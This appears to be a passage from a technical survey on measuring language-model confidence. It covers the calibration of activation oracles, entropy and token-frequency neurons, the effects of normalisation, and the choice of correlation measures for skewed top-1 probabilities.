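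Adding criticism, approval or irrelevant remarks to the prompt raised stated confidence in each case but weakened its correlation with answer probability. Asking for a confidence rating hardly changed the answer probabilities, so researchers can probably collect both measures in one run.

On two tasks with free-form answers, Zhang and colleagues replaced answer probability with semantic entropy, estimated from five sampled answers. Stated confidence tracked semantic entropy better on TriviaQA, which asks for short facts, than on CoQA, which asks conversational questions. Their estimate groups answers with the same meaning and averages −log p over the groups without weighting each group by its probability. For groups with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, this gives 1.42 nats instead of the weighted 0.80, so semantic entropies from different papers are not always on the same scale.

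Stated confidence can be useful even when it agrees only weakly with answer probability. In a small test with GPT-4.1 nano, weighting sixteen sampled answers by their stated confidence raised accuracy from 73.1% to 78.3%.

### Calibration of activation oracles

Confidence measures also matter for interpretability tools that are themselves language models. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations in ordinary language. The other model is the target. The oracle receives the target's activations through a direct change to its own residual stream:

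new r = r + s · ‖r‖ · h/‖h‖

Here r is the oracle's own vector, h is the target's vector, and s is the strength, normally 1. The formula uses only the direction of h, scaled to the length of r.

Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested four oracles on targets that had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever writing it. There were 20 secret words and 6,000 trials for each oracle and method. The first row below uses the probability of the oracle's answer word, and the second uses agreement among twenty answers sampled at a temperature of one. Each cell gives ECE, then AUROC:

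| Measure | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.255 / 0.840 | 0.131 / 0.835 | 0.037 / 0.666 | 0.151 / 0.905 |
| Agreement | 0.057 / 0.829 | 0.147 / 0.851 | 0.177 / 0.724 | 0.134 / 0.887 |
| Probability of the label "very high" | 0.425 / 0.812 | 0.069 / 0.778 | 0.181 / 0.635 | 0.088 / 0.813 |
| Stated number | 0.582 / 0.516 | 0.753 / 0.404 | 0.783 / 0.500 | 0.562 / 0.531 |
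| Choice among the 20 words | 0.078 / 0.940 | 0.080 / 0.936 | 0.090 / 0.922 | 0.131 / 0.959 |

On Qwen3-8B, agreement was far better calibrated than answer probability, with an ECE of 5.7% against 25.5%. Among the other oracles, answer probability was better calibrated on Qwen3.6-27B and much better on Gemma-2-9B, while the two were close on Gemma-3-27B. Even on Qwen3-8B, answer probability ranked right and wrong answers slightly better than agreement did, and it needed one generation instead of twenty. Its calibration error on that model came from underconfidence, whereas most chat models give probabilities that are too high.

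How well agreement is calibrated also depends on the sampling temperature, since a higher temperature lowers agreement. Torrielli and colleagues recommend choosing the temperature at which average agreement matches accuracy on a few secret words that the researcher already knows. Five words were enough in their tests. The best temperature ranged from 1.0 on Qwen3-8B to 2.0 on Qwen3.6-27B.

They also report that rescaling answer probability works about as well as resampling when labelled examples are available. This is true when the examples include the same secret words as the test. On Qwen3-8B, fitting a two-parameter correction to a random half of the trials cut the ECE of answer probability from 0.258 to 0.018. Fitting it on ten words and testing it on the other ten cut ECE only from 0.172 to 0.128. The second test is closer to the situation of an auditor looking for an unknown secret.

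Scoring the 20 candidate words directly gave the best AUROC on every oracle and raised accuracy on Qwen3-8B from 41% to 65%. This method removes surface-form competition from generic words such as "secret" and "password", but it requires a list that contains the right word. The numerical confidence that an oracle stated was useless on all four oracles, and on Qwen3.6-27B it was higher on average for wrong answers than for right ones.

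All four oracles come from one training recipe, and the task has only 20 possible answers. The scores also measure the oracle's confidence in its report about the target. To find out how confident the target was in its own next token, a researcher still has to look at the target's output distribution.

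## Components inside the network that sharpen or flatten the output

Some parts of a language model change how peaked its output distribution is, usually without changing the most likely token. The best understood are entropy neurons, a small group in the last MLP layer. Katz and Belinkov noticed them in GPT-2 in 2023. Gurnee and colleagues named them in 2024, after finding that increasing their activations changed the output's entropy more than increasing the activations of other neurons. Stolfo and colleagues then worked out how they act.

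### How a neuron flattens the output

A neuron multiplies a fixed vector, its output weights, by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream. Most neurons in the last layer raise the logits of some tokens and lower those of others. An entropy neuron instead adds a long vector in directions that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero. This barely changes the residual vector's dot product with any token's unembedding vector, but it makes the residual vector longer. The final normalisation then divides by a larger number, so all the logits shrink by about the same factor.

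Suppose the final residual vector has length 100 and produces the logits 5, 3 and 1. An entropy neuron adds a vector of length 75 at right angles to it, in the ignored directions. The new length is √(100² + 75²) = 125, so the logits shrink to 4, 2.4 and 0.8. The top-1 probability falls from 0.867 to 0.805, as it would at a temperature of 1.25.

The same mechanism can sharpen the output. If other components have already written 75 in an ignored direction, a neuron that writes 45 in the opposite direction leaves 30 there. The length falls from 125 to 104, so the logits grow by about 20%.

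The ranking of tokens stays exactly the same only if the normalisation adds no bias β. GPT-2 has this bias, and its contribution to the logits doesn't shrink when the other contributions do, so it can occasionally change the order of nearly tied tokens. Llama models don't have this bias.

### Finding entropy neurons from the weights

One of the three measures researchers use to find entropy neurons is the weight norm, the length of a neuron's output weight vector. Training usually penalizes large weights, so a neuron with a high norm probably does something useful.

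Another is the logit variance:

LogitVar = variance over all tokens t of cos(Wₜ, w)

Here Wₜ is the unembedding row for token t, w is the neuron's output weights, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. A low variance means the neuron shifts all logits by nearly the same amount, a shift that the softmax cancels. Entropy neurons have a high norm but a low logit variance, which is odd for neurons so close to the output.

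To explain it, Stolfo and colleagues applied a singular value decomposition to the unembedding matrix. This lists directions in the residual stream in order of how strongly the matrix responds to them. GPT-2 Small has 768 directions, and the response drops sharply to almost zero at around the 755th. The remaining directions form what they call an effective null space. The last measure is the share of a neuron's norm in that space:

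ρ = (length of the part of w in the null space) / (length of w)

With a null space of 12 out of 768 dimensions, a random vector would have a ρ of about √(12/768) = 0.125. Entropy neurons write almost entirely into the null space, so their ρ is close to 1. Because ρ compares lengths, a neuron with a ρ of 0.95 still has a part outside the null space that is 0.31 times as long as the whole vector and can affect individual tokens.

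Training surprisingly leaves some directions nearly unused, and Stolfo and colleagues suspect the cause is dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. They compared two versions of Pythia 160M, a small open model, that differed only in dropout. The version with dropout responded more weakly to its least important directions, especially the last ten or so. This is only one pair of models, but it suggests that entropy neurons may depend on training choices that vary between developers.

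### Freezing the normalisation

The weights suggest a mechanism, and Stolfo and colleagues tested it by ablation, which means removing a component's contribution and measuring what changes. They set a neuron's activation n to its average n̄, which turns the final residual vector x into

x′ = x + (n̄ − n) · w

They then measured the change in the model's loss in two ways. For the total effect, they let the normalisation respond to x′ as usual. For the direct effect, they kept the scale it had used for x, so the neuron could affect the output only through its dot products with the unembedding rows. The share of the effect that passes through the normalisation scale is

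share = 1 − direct effect / total effect

If ablating a neuron changes the loss by 0.010 on average, but by only 0.002 with the scale frozen, the scale accounts for 80% of the effect. This share can be negative, because a neuron's direct effect on the loss may oppose its effect through the scale.

In GPT-2 Small, they compared six entropy neurons with 100 randomly chosen neurons from the same layer. Freezing the scale made no significant difference for the random neurons but removed much of the effect of the entropy neurons. They repeated the analysis on other models, using text from C4, a large collection of web pages:

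| Model | Tokens | Share of entropy neurons' effect through normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 25,600 | about 80% |
| Phi-2 | 12,800 | about 80% |
| LLaMA2 7B | 7,680 | about 80% |
| Pythia 410M | 25,600 | 30–40% |
| Gemma 2B | 7,680 | 30–40% |

The mechanism therefore explains most of these neurons' effect in three of the models but less than half in Pythia and Gemma, where neurons with the same weight signature also act on the logits directly. In a separate test on 4,000 tokens, ablating a group of neurons in LLaMA2 7B changed the output's entropy but rarely the predicted token.

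### Hedging, and the case of repeated text

Lowering a model's confidence raises the loss slightly when the model is right and reduces it much more when the model is wrong. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.98 to one token and 0.02 to another, and an entropy neuron shrinks the logits by a fifth. The probabilities become 0.957 and 0.043. The loss rises by 0.02 if the first token is correct and falls by 0.76 if the second is. The change therefore lowers the average loss whenever the model is wrong more than about 3% of the time at that level of confidence.

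Neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 Small flattens the output. Stolfo and colleagues capped its activation at its average value and compared the loss on each token. Without the cap, loss was slightly higher where the model had been right and much lower where it had been confidently wrong. In one passage, the model assigned high probability to "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron's activity reduced the resulting loss. The strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA2 7B had a similar effect.

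Repeated text helps show when entropy neurons become active. Models recognise repetition partly through induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it. Stolfo and colleagues ran GPT-2 Small on 100-token passages, each followed by a copy of itself. Entropy and loss fell sharply in the second copy because the model could predict it from the first. The activations of four of the six entropy neurons also changed substantially.

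They then held each neuron at its average level from the first copy. Doing this to neuron 2378 cut the entropy in the second copy by up to 70%, making the model far more confident. In natural web text with repeated six-token phrases, it cut entropy by up to 20%. Some other entropy neurons had a small opposite effect. This fits the geometry above, where writing into the null space can either shorten or lengthen the residual vector.

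To find out what activates neuron 2378, Stolfo and colleagues forced the most important induction head to attend only to the first token of the sequence, where such heads tend to attend when inactive. The neuron's average activation fell from about 9 to 4. When they instead replaced the head's output with its average output during repetition, the activation stayed near 8. That average no longer identifies which token to copy, so the neuron must mostly respond to a general signal that text is repeating.

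A neuron's correlation with top-1 probability can be misleading about its effect. On repeated text, neuron 2378's activation rises along with the model's confidence, so it would correlate positively with top-1 probability. A researcher might then conclude that the neuron makes the model more confident, although it lowers confidence. Repetition raises both the activation and the probability, and the probability rises despite the neuron's effect.

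### Token frequency neurons

Stolfo and colleagues also discovered token frequency neurons, which move the output distribution towards or away from the overall frequencies of tokens in text. These frequencies are a sensible default when a model can't predict the next token well. In Pythia 410M, whose training text is public, output distributions with higher entropy tended to be closer to these frequencies.

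The relevant direction is a list with one number for each token:

vₜ = log fₜ − (average of log f over the vocabulary)

Here fₜ is the frequency of token t. Adding a multiple of v to the logits favours common tokens, and subtracting it favours rare ones. To measure how much of a neuron's effect on the loss comes from changing the logits along v, Stolfo and colleagues ablated the neuron, restored the logits' original component along v, and compared the change in loss with that of an ordinary ablation. The method parallels the frozen normalisation, but holds the component along v fixed instead of the scale. For some neurons in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B, about 60% of the effect came from this component.

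Unlike a change of scale, adding a multiple of v can either raise or lower the top-1 probability. Suppose one token is 1,000 times as common as another. Adding 0.1 · v raises the common token's logit by 0.69 relative to the rare one's, which doubles its odds. A top-1 probability of 0.80 then rises to 0.89 if the top token is the common one and falls to 0.67 if it is the rare one.

Neuron 417 in the last layer of Pythia 410M has output weights that suppress common tokens, yet on ordinary text its activity moved the output closer to the token frequencies and lowered confidence. Stolfo and colleagues infer that without this neuron's activity, the model predicts common tokens more often than their frequency warrants. On repeated text, however, returning the neuron to its average activation raised the entropy, so its activity was making the model more confident. This is likely because the model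 can predict rare words confidently in a repeated passage, and suppressing common tokens lowers the probability of the alternatives.

### GPT-2 without normalisation

If entropy neurons act through normalisation, they should stop working in a model without it. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, built such models from all four sizes of GPT-2. They went through the normalisations one at a time, replacing each one's varying scale with a fixed average, and continued training so the model could adapt. On filtered test text, the finished models' loss was only 0.03 to 0.10 higher than that of the best version with normalisation.

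In GPT-2 Medium, the same three neurons had the strongest entropy-neuron signature before and after normalisation was removed. In the original model, ablating all three lowered the output's entropy by more than 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%. In the model without normalisation, ablating them had no measurable effect on either. This confirms that entropy neurons in GPT-2 act through normalisation, and shows that a neuron can keep the weights of an entropy neuron after losing its function.

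Removing normalisation also made the models overconfident. GPT-2 Medium's average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper prints 0.0019 for the original model, but gives an interval of 0.018 to 0.020.) Ablating the top three neurons changes entropy by 3%, so their loss can't explain a drop of nearly 12%. Baroni and colleagues also ablated the top three neurons in a version of GPT-2 Small that had received the same extra training but kept its normalisation. Its entropy then matched that of the model without normalisation, but its loss still differed by about 0.06. They conclude that the overconfidence has other causes too, perhaps including the more variable size of the inputs that attention and MLP layers throughout the network now receive.

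### Base and chat models

Post-training tends to raise a model's output probabilities above its accuracy, and a change in the entropy neurons would be a simple explanation. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, looked for one. In each model's last MLP layer, they took the quarter of neurons with the highest weight norm and selected the ten with the lowest logit variance. They then counted how many of the ten were the same before and after post-training. Some of the later models had only supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example responses, while the instruct models had completed every stage:

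| Base model | Compared with | Shared entropy neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fine-tuned version | 10 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instruct version | 8 of 10 |
| Mistral 7B | Fine-tuned version | 8 of 10 |
| Mistral 7B | Instruct version | 9 of 10 |
| Llama 2 7B | Instruct version | 9 of 10 |

The shared neurons' combination of norm and logit variance also differed by at most 2%. Du and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons can't explain the difference in confidence between base and post-trained models.

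The evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that post-training does not noticeably replace these neurons or change their output weights. Du and colleagues did not measure activations or ablate anything, and a neuron's effect depends on its activation as well as its weights. In the earlier example, reducing the neuron's activation to 40% of its former value would shorten the vector it writes from 75 to 30, and every logit would grow by about 20%. Post-training could cause such a reduction by changing earlier layers, without altering the neuron's output weights. Weights can be misleading, as in the GPT-2 models without normalisation, whose entropy neurons looked intact but had no effect.

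We would also expect a high overlap if post-training makes only small changes to weights in general. A better test would compare the normalisation scale and these neurons' activations in base and chat models run on the same text.

### Context against memory

Entropy neurons become active when induction heads copy from the context, so these neurons might also affect whether a model answers from its prompt or from its training. *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) tested this with prompts that state a falsehood and then repeat its opening, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". The model can answer from the prompt ("Italy"), from its training ("France") or with something else.

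They selected entropy neurons by logit variance and ρ, set them to their average activations, and counted how often the source of the answer changed. For comparison they ablated 100 random sets of the same number of neurons. In the last two columns below, the average for the random sets is in brackets:

| Model | Answers whose source changed | Percentile among random sets | Memory to context | Something else to context |
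|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.3% | 98 | 0.0% (1.2%) | 3.3% (0.4%) |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.1% | 92.5 | 0.0% (0.3%) | 2.0% (0.7%) |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.0% | 99 | 0.4% (0.2%) | 2.5% (0.3%) |
| Mistral 7B | 0.5% | 91 | 2.2% (0.6%) | 0.0% (0.3%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.5% | 99 | 0.5% (0.9%) | 6.2% (0.2%) |

Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying from the context. Ablating these neurons had a larger effect than ablating most random sets of neurons, but it changed at most one answer in a hundred. In four of the five models, the largest shift towards the context came from answers that had matched neither the context nor the model's memory. Phi-1.5 and Mistral 7B were the only models in which answers from memory switched to the context more often than in the random ablations. The results are therefore weak evidence that entropy neurons settle conflicts between context and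 memory.

The changed answers are also not evidence about confidence, because the models used greedy decoding and scaling all the logits equally could not have changed their answers. Llama's normalisation has no bias, so in a Llama model every changed answer must come from the small part of the neurons' output that reaches individual logits.

### Newer and larger models

The models in these entropy-neuron experiments have at most eight billion parameters, and the newest model families date from 2024. Researchers have also tested the newer models less thoroughly. They have both frozen and removed the normalisation in GPT-2, and have frozen it in LLaMA2 7B. For Llama 3 8B, Tighidet and colleagues measured only changed answers, and for Llama 3.1 8B, Du and colleagues compared only weights.

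The method for identifying these neurons may also need to change. Tighidet and colleagues chose entropy neurons in Llama 3 8B by logit variance and ρ and found that they had lower weight norms than other neurons, whereas the entropy neurons in GPT-2 had higher norms. Du and colleagues considered only neurons with high norms, so they may have missed the entropy neurons in the closely related Llama 3.1 8B.

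Model size may matter even within one family. Baroni and colleagues report that GPT-2 XL differed from the smaller versions because ablating its top three neurons increased confidence instead of decreasing it. This difference is hard to interpret, since they also measured an increase in GPT-2 Medium. Current models, particularly those trained to reason at length, may not regulate their confidence in the same way as GPT-2.

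### What direct effects leave out

Direct logit attribution is a common way to find which components produced a prediction. The researcher multiplies a component's output by the unembedding matrix, using the model's normalisation scale for that token, to calculate how much the component adds to each logit if the scale stays fixed. For the entropy neuron in the first example, this contribution would be zero for every token, even though the neuron lowered the top-1 probability from 0.867 to 0.805.

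Any component can change the length of the residual vector, so the error isn't limited to entropy neurons. Baroni and colleagues measured the error for the attention heads of GPT-2 Small on 1,000 passages of 512 tokens. They compared each head's direct logit attribution for the correct token with the change in that logit when they subtracted the head's output and recalculated the normalisation. The average error was 49% of the average true effect (95% interval 30% to 66%), and it was zero in the model without normalisation.

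A change in top-1 probability can therefore come from the scale alone, with no change in the evidence for one token over another. In the first example, the gap between the top two logits shrinks from 2 to 1.6 as the vector's length grows from 100 to 125. The gap multiplied by the length is 200 both times, because the neuron did not change the rest of the network's contribution to either token's logit before normalisation. Where the normalisation has no bias, researchers can calculate this product at every position and record it alongside the top-1 probability. An activation that correlates with the length of the residual vector but not with the product tracks the scale of the logits, even if its correlation with top-1 probability is high.

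## Choosing a correlation measure for a bounded, skewed quantity

Pearson's correlation is the usual choice for relating an activation to top-1 probability, but it works best when the relationship is linear. The relationship is rarely linear, because top-1 probability cannot exceed 1 and is often just below 1 for a large share of tokens.

### How top-1 probability is distributed

In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured how skewed a reasoning model's output distribution is. They had Qwen3-8B solve competition mathematics problems at a temperature of one and calculated the entropy at more than a million token positions. Entropy was below 0.01 nats at 50.64% of positions and above 0.672 nats at 20%.

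These figures put limits on the top-1 probability p. When p is at least 0.5, entropy is lowest if a single rival token has all the remaining probability:

lowest entropy = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

This equals 0.01 at p = 0.9987 and 0.672 at p = 0.60, so the top-1 probability was above 0.9987 for at least half of the positions and above 0.60 for at least 80%.

Other models write text that is similarly predictable to them. *InfoSFT* (2026) reports that the tokens in correct answers to mathematics and coding questions had average probabilities of 90.5% to 93.6% under the Qwen and Llama models that wrote them. The average top-1 probability was at least as high, since no token's probability can exceed the top-1 probability. *SpecExec* (2024) found that in ordinary conversations, the chat version of Llama 2 70B assigned 90% to 98% of the probability to the one to four most likely tokens.

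Human-written text is harder to predict. *Infini-gram* (2024) reports a perplexity of 4.59 for Llama 2 70B on a varied collection of documents, an average loss of 1.52 nats per token. A calibrated model's average entropy equals its average loss, so if Llama 2 70B is calibrated, its entropy on this text would average 1.52 nats, far higher than at most positions in the reasoning text. GPT-2 Small's perplexity of 22.82 corresponds to 3.13 nats. *On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) found that human and generated text differ most among the least likely tokens. In that group, a separate scoring model gave generated tokens 9.69 times the average probability of human-written ones, compared with 1.38 times among the rest.

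Post-training and the type of text also change the shape of the distribution. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measures the branching factor, the exponential of the average entropy per token, which can be read as the number of equally likely continuations. Post-training typically cut it by a factor of two to five, and at the start of a response it could fall from 12 to 1.2. *OSPD* (2026) found mostly low entropy in mathematics, mostly high entropy in open chat, and two peaks in role-play, where low-entropy tokens were mainly facts about the character and high-entropy tokens were mainly fillers and discourse markers. A unit that only distinguished facts from fillers would correlate with confidence in the role-play text. Researchers should therefore plot the distribution for their own model and text before choosing a measure.

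### Four measures of association

Let a be the activation at a position and y the measure of confidence, which may be the top-1 probability or its log-odds. Pearson's correlation is

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

where ā and ȳ are the averages. It is 1 or −1 when the points lie exactly on a sloping line.

Spearman's correlation replaces each value with its rank and applies Pearson's formula. Tied values each receive the average of the ranks they occupy. Spearman's correlation is 1 if y always rises with a, even if the relation is curved.

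Kendall's correlation compares pairs of positions. A pair is concordant if the position with the higher activation also has the higher confidence, and discordant if it has the lower:

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs

Suppose activations of 1, 2, 3 and 4 go with top-1 probabilities of 0.5, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.99. Five of the six pairs are concordant and one is discordant, so Kendall's correlation is 4/6 = 0.67, while Spearman's is 0.80. A study that reports a Kendall correlation of 0.67 may therefore have found as strong a relation as one that reports a Spearman correlation of 0.80. A common version of Kendall's correlation, tau-b, adjusts the denominator for ties.

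Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. If the researcher sorts both variables into bins, it is

I = Σ P(a, y) · log[P(a, y) / (P(a) · P(y))]

summed over all combinations of bins. It is zero only when the binned variables are independent, so it can detect relations of any shape, but it has no sign. Estimates from small samples are also too high. With k bins for each variable and n independent positions, unrelated variables have an estimated mutual information of about (k − 1)²/2n nats. Ten bins each and 1,000 positions give 0.04 nats, as much as a real correlation of 0.28 between two normally distributed variables. Shuffling the activations and recalculating shows how large this bias is.

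| Measure | Detects | Effect of replacing probability with log-odds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson | Straight-line relations | Changes | Sensitive to extreme values |
| Spearman | Steadily rising or falling relations | None | Ties, and no information about size |
| Kendall | Steadily rising or falling relations | None | Ties, and no information about size |
| Mutual information | Any dependence | None with equal-count bins | No direction, and biased upwards |

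*Confidence Under the Hood* (2024) correlates token probabilities with stated confidence, using Spearman's correlation because the data aren't normally distributed. That reason is weaker than it sounds, because Pearson's correlation is well defined for any data that vary, and normality matters mainly for its significance test in small samples. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), which compares the activations of image-recognition units, gives a better reason for using Spearman, which is that activations can be similar without being linearly related. It also plots Pearson's correlation for comparison.

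### One activation on three scales

Suppose an activation equals the log-odds of the top token exactly:

| Activation | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 probability | 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.982 | 0.998 | 0.9997 |
| Log-probability | −0.693 | −0.127 | −0.018 | −0.002 | −0.0003 |

The activation rises by 2 each time, but the probability rises by 0.381 at the first step and by only 0.002 at the last. The correlations are:

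| Measure | With probability | With log-probability | With log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.83 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Spearman | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Kendall | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Pearson's correlation between the activation and the probability is 0.83, even though the activation determines the probability perfectly. The correlation is below 1 because the relationship is curved, but a reader who saw only the coefficient could mistake the shortfall for noise. Taking the logarithm of the probability lowers the correlation slightly, because log-probability also has a ceiling, at zero.

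This example favours log-odds by construction. An activation equal to the probability would have a Pearson correlation of 1 with probability and 0.83 with log-odds. If a network contained both activations, which one a study called the "confidence neuron" would depend on the scale used. Spearman correlation would rank them equally because they put the inputs in the same order, but it would not show which scale the network uses.

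### Extreme activations

Activations have no upper limit, and a few very large ones can dominate Pearson's correlation. Suppose an activation has a standard deviation of 1 and no relation to top-1 probability at 990 positions. At another ten positions, the activation is 100 and the top-1 probability is two standard deviations below average. Pearson's correlation over all 1,000 positions is about −0.20, entirely because of those ten. Spearman's is about −0.03, because it uses only the order of the activations and ignores how far 100 is above the next largest value.

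Spearman's correlation uses ranks, but this doesn't protect it against large groups of outliers. *What can go wrong when observations are not independently and identically distributed* adds outliers to 100 points with almost no correlation. With one outlier, Pearson's correlation grew as the outlier moved further away, while Spearman's did not change with the distance. With 100 outliers, both were inflated by similar amounts. Text that contains hundreds of headings or repeated templates could have the same effect.

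"Skipped" correlations limit the influence of outliers by discarding points far from the main cloud before calculating the correlation. *Robust Correlation Analyses* found in simulations that they performed well when outliers made both Pearson and Spearman badly wrong, but that on normally distributed data they had up to 23% less power than Pearson to detect a real relation. They also assume that outliers are contamination, which is often false in interpretability. A neuron that activates only in rare contexts produces outliers when it activates, so discarding them would remove the behaviour under study. It is safer to report the correlation with and without the extreme positions, and to read the text at those positions.

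### Features that are mostly zero

Sparse-autoencoder features are zero at most positions, and all those zeros share one rank. This limits how high Spearman's correlation can go. If a feature is active at a fraction q of positions, the highest possible value is

√(1 − (1 − q)³)

A feature that is active at only 1% of positions can have a Spearman correlation with confidence of at most 0.17, even if those are the most confident positions and its activation always rises with confidence across them. The maximum is 0.38 for a feature active at 5% of positions and 0.52 for one active at 10%. Ranking features by Spearman correlation therefore favours those that are active often.

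Ties also invalidate a popular shortcut for calculating Spearman's correlation, which *Confidence Under the Hood* prints as its definition:

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Here dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks at position i. The shortcut is exact only when there are no ties. For a feature active at 1% of positions and unrelated to confidence, it gives about 0.49 instead of zero. Standard software avoids this error by applying Pearson's formula to the ranks.

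If a feature is never active in the sample, its correlation is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a study of features in vision models, counts these undefined scores separately. It scored each feature on only ten held-out images, and a feature is more likely to be inactive throughout a small sample. Replacing undefined correlations with zero would wrongly suggest that the researcher had tested these features and found no relation.

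Pearson's correlation has a similar limit, which affects how we should read *The Confidence Manifold* (2026). The study tested 24,576 features from the middle of GPT-2 for correlation with answer correctness. Nearly 89% of the features were active 1% to 10% of the time. Only 307 correlated significantly with correctness, and the strongest correlation was 0.238, so no single feature explained more than 6% of the variance. Linear probes explained over 35%, and the paper concludes that confidence is spread over many features.

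But a very informative feature can have a correlation of only 0.238. If half the answers are wrong, a feature that switches on for 5% of answers, all of them wrong, has a correlation of 0.23 with error. The correlation is low because the feature misses most errors, even though it never gives a false alarm. The comparison with probes is also uneven, because the features came from layer 6 and the probes worked best at layer 11. The paper's conclusion may still be correct, but the low correlations of individual features are weak evidence for it.

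For sparse features, researchers can report how often the feature is active, the average top-1 probability when it is active and when it isn't, and the correlation among active positions alone. They can also report AUROC, but it shouldn't be the only measure. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) compared 18 measures of how well a description fits a neuron's activations, using sanity tests with missing and extra labels. Correlation passed, while recall and AUROC failed.

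### Restricted range

A correlation depends on how much confidence varies in the sample. Suppose an activation has a Pearson correlation r with log-odds over all tokens, and the researcher keeps only a subset in which the standard deviation of the log-odds is k times as large. If the relation is a straight line with even scatter, the new correlation is

r′ = k·r / √(1 − r² + k²r²)

If the correlation is 0.6, halving the spread of confidence reduces it to 0.35. Doubling the spread, for example by keeping only very confident and very unsure tokens, raises it to 0.83. The slope is the same in all three samples, so the activation's relation to confidence hasn't changed.

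Top-1 probabilities from chat models often have a restricted range even without any selection by the researcher. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* found that Qwen3.6-27B gave its most likely first token an average probability of 97.4%, which leaves little variation to correlate with another variable. Larger models can have this problem even without chat training. *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning* (2023) reports that on two sets of questions, nearly all confidences from the 13B and 30B models it tested were above 0.8.

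Reasoning can remove almost all the remaining variation in confidence. *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) had models rate videos on a five-point scale and measured the top rating's share of the probability on the five options. With reasoning on, the shares were typically very close to 1 in all three reasoning models tested. They were more spread out with little or no reasoning. A weak correlation with reasoning on would reveal little about the activations, because confidence barely varies.

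The range of confidences can also shrink at the lower end. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, tested Pythia models of increasing size on MMLU, where all of them scored only slightly above chance. The larger models' confidences fell within a narrower and lower interval. A narrower range can weaken a correlation, so a study that found weaker correlations in larger models would need to rule out this effect before claiming that their internal representations were different.

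### Relations that change direction

An activation can completely determine top-1 probability and still have no correlation with it. Suppose one coordinate of the residual vector lies in a direction that the unembedding matrix maps to zero, and the rest of the vector has length 100. If the coordinate takes the values −75, 0 and 75, the vector's length is 125, 100 and 125. The final normalization divides by this length, so if the logits are 5, 3 and 1 when the coordinate is 0, the top-1 probability is 0.805, 0.867 and 0.805.

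Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's correlations are all zero here because the fall on one side cancels the rise on the other. If the coordinate's three values are equally common, its mutual information with top-1 probability is 0.64 nats, the full entropy of the top-1 probability. Correlating the coordinate's absolute value with top-1 probability would also detect the relation.

This problem mainly affects activations that can be positive or negative, such as coordinates of the residual stream. Sparse-autoencoder features usually can't be negative, but confidence could still rise and then fall as a feature becomes more active. Plotting average confidence against activation for the most important units is an easy way to check for this.

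### Probabilities rounded to one

With finite logits, the softmax can never give a token a probability of exactly 1. Computers nevertheless store probabilities with limited precision, and values close enough to 1 become 1. The cut-off depends on the number format:

| Format | Rounds to 1 above | Log-odds at the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16, 16 bits | 0.9980 | 6.2 |
| float16, 16 bits | 0.99976 | 8.3 |
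| float32, 32 bits | 0.99999997 | 17.3 |

Researchers often run models in bfloat16 to save memory. If they also stored top-1 probabilities in that format, at least half the tokens in Wang, Yu and colleagues' reasoning text would have a probability of exactly 1. These tokens would all tie in rank and have infinite log-odds.

Dropping infinite log-odds removes the most confident tokens and so restricts the range. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) excluded control tokens with log-probabilities of exactly zero. This is reasonable because control tokens only mark the structure of a conversation, but dropping ordinary words this way would bias the sample towards uncertain positions. Replacing 1 with an arbitrary value such as 0.9999 keeps the tokens, but the value chosen can considerably change Pearson's correlation with log-odds.

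Calculating log-odds directly from the logits is better because it avoids subtracting a rounded probability from 1. The sum of the other tokens' exponentials needs at least 32-bit precision because it includes many tiny terms. *Cut Your Losses in Large-Vocabulary Language Models* (2024) shows that average probability falls below numerical precision very quickly down the ranking of tokens.

Extra precision at this stage can't recover detail lost when the model rounded its logits. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring bfloat16 values are 0.125 apart, so small differences in log-odds between tokens may be rounding error. Researchers can avoid much of this error by running the unembedding step in 32-bit precision.

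### What each remedy costs

Probability, log-probability and log-odds give weight to different parts of the range:

| Change in top-1 probability | Probability | Log-probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.5 | 0.49 | 3.91 | 4.60 |
| 0.5 to 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 4.60 |
| 0.99 to 0.9999 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 4.62 |

Log-odds treat the change from 0.99 to 0.9999 as slightly larger than the change from 0.5 to 0.99. This weighting suits a study of how the network computes its logits, since log-odds are a direct function of them. But when half the tokens have probabilities above 0.9987, much of the correlation may depend on differences between near-certain tokens that hardly affect the model's output.

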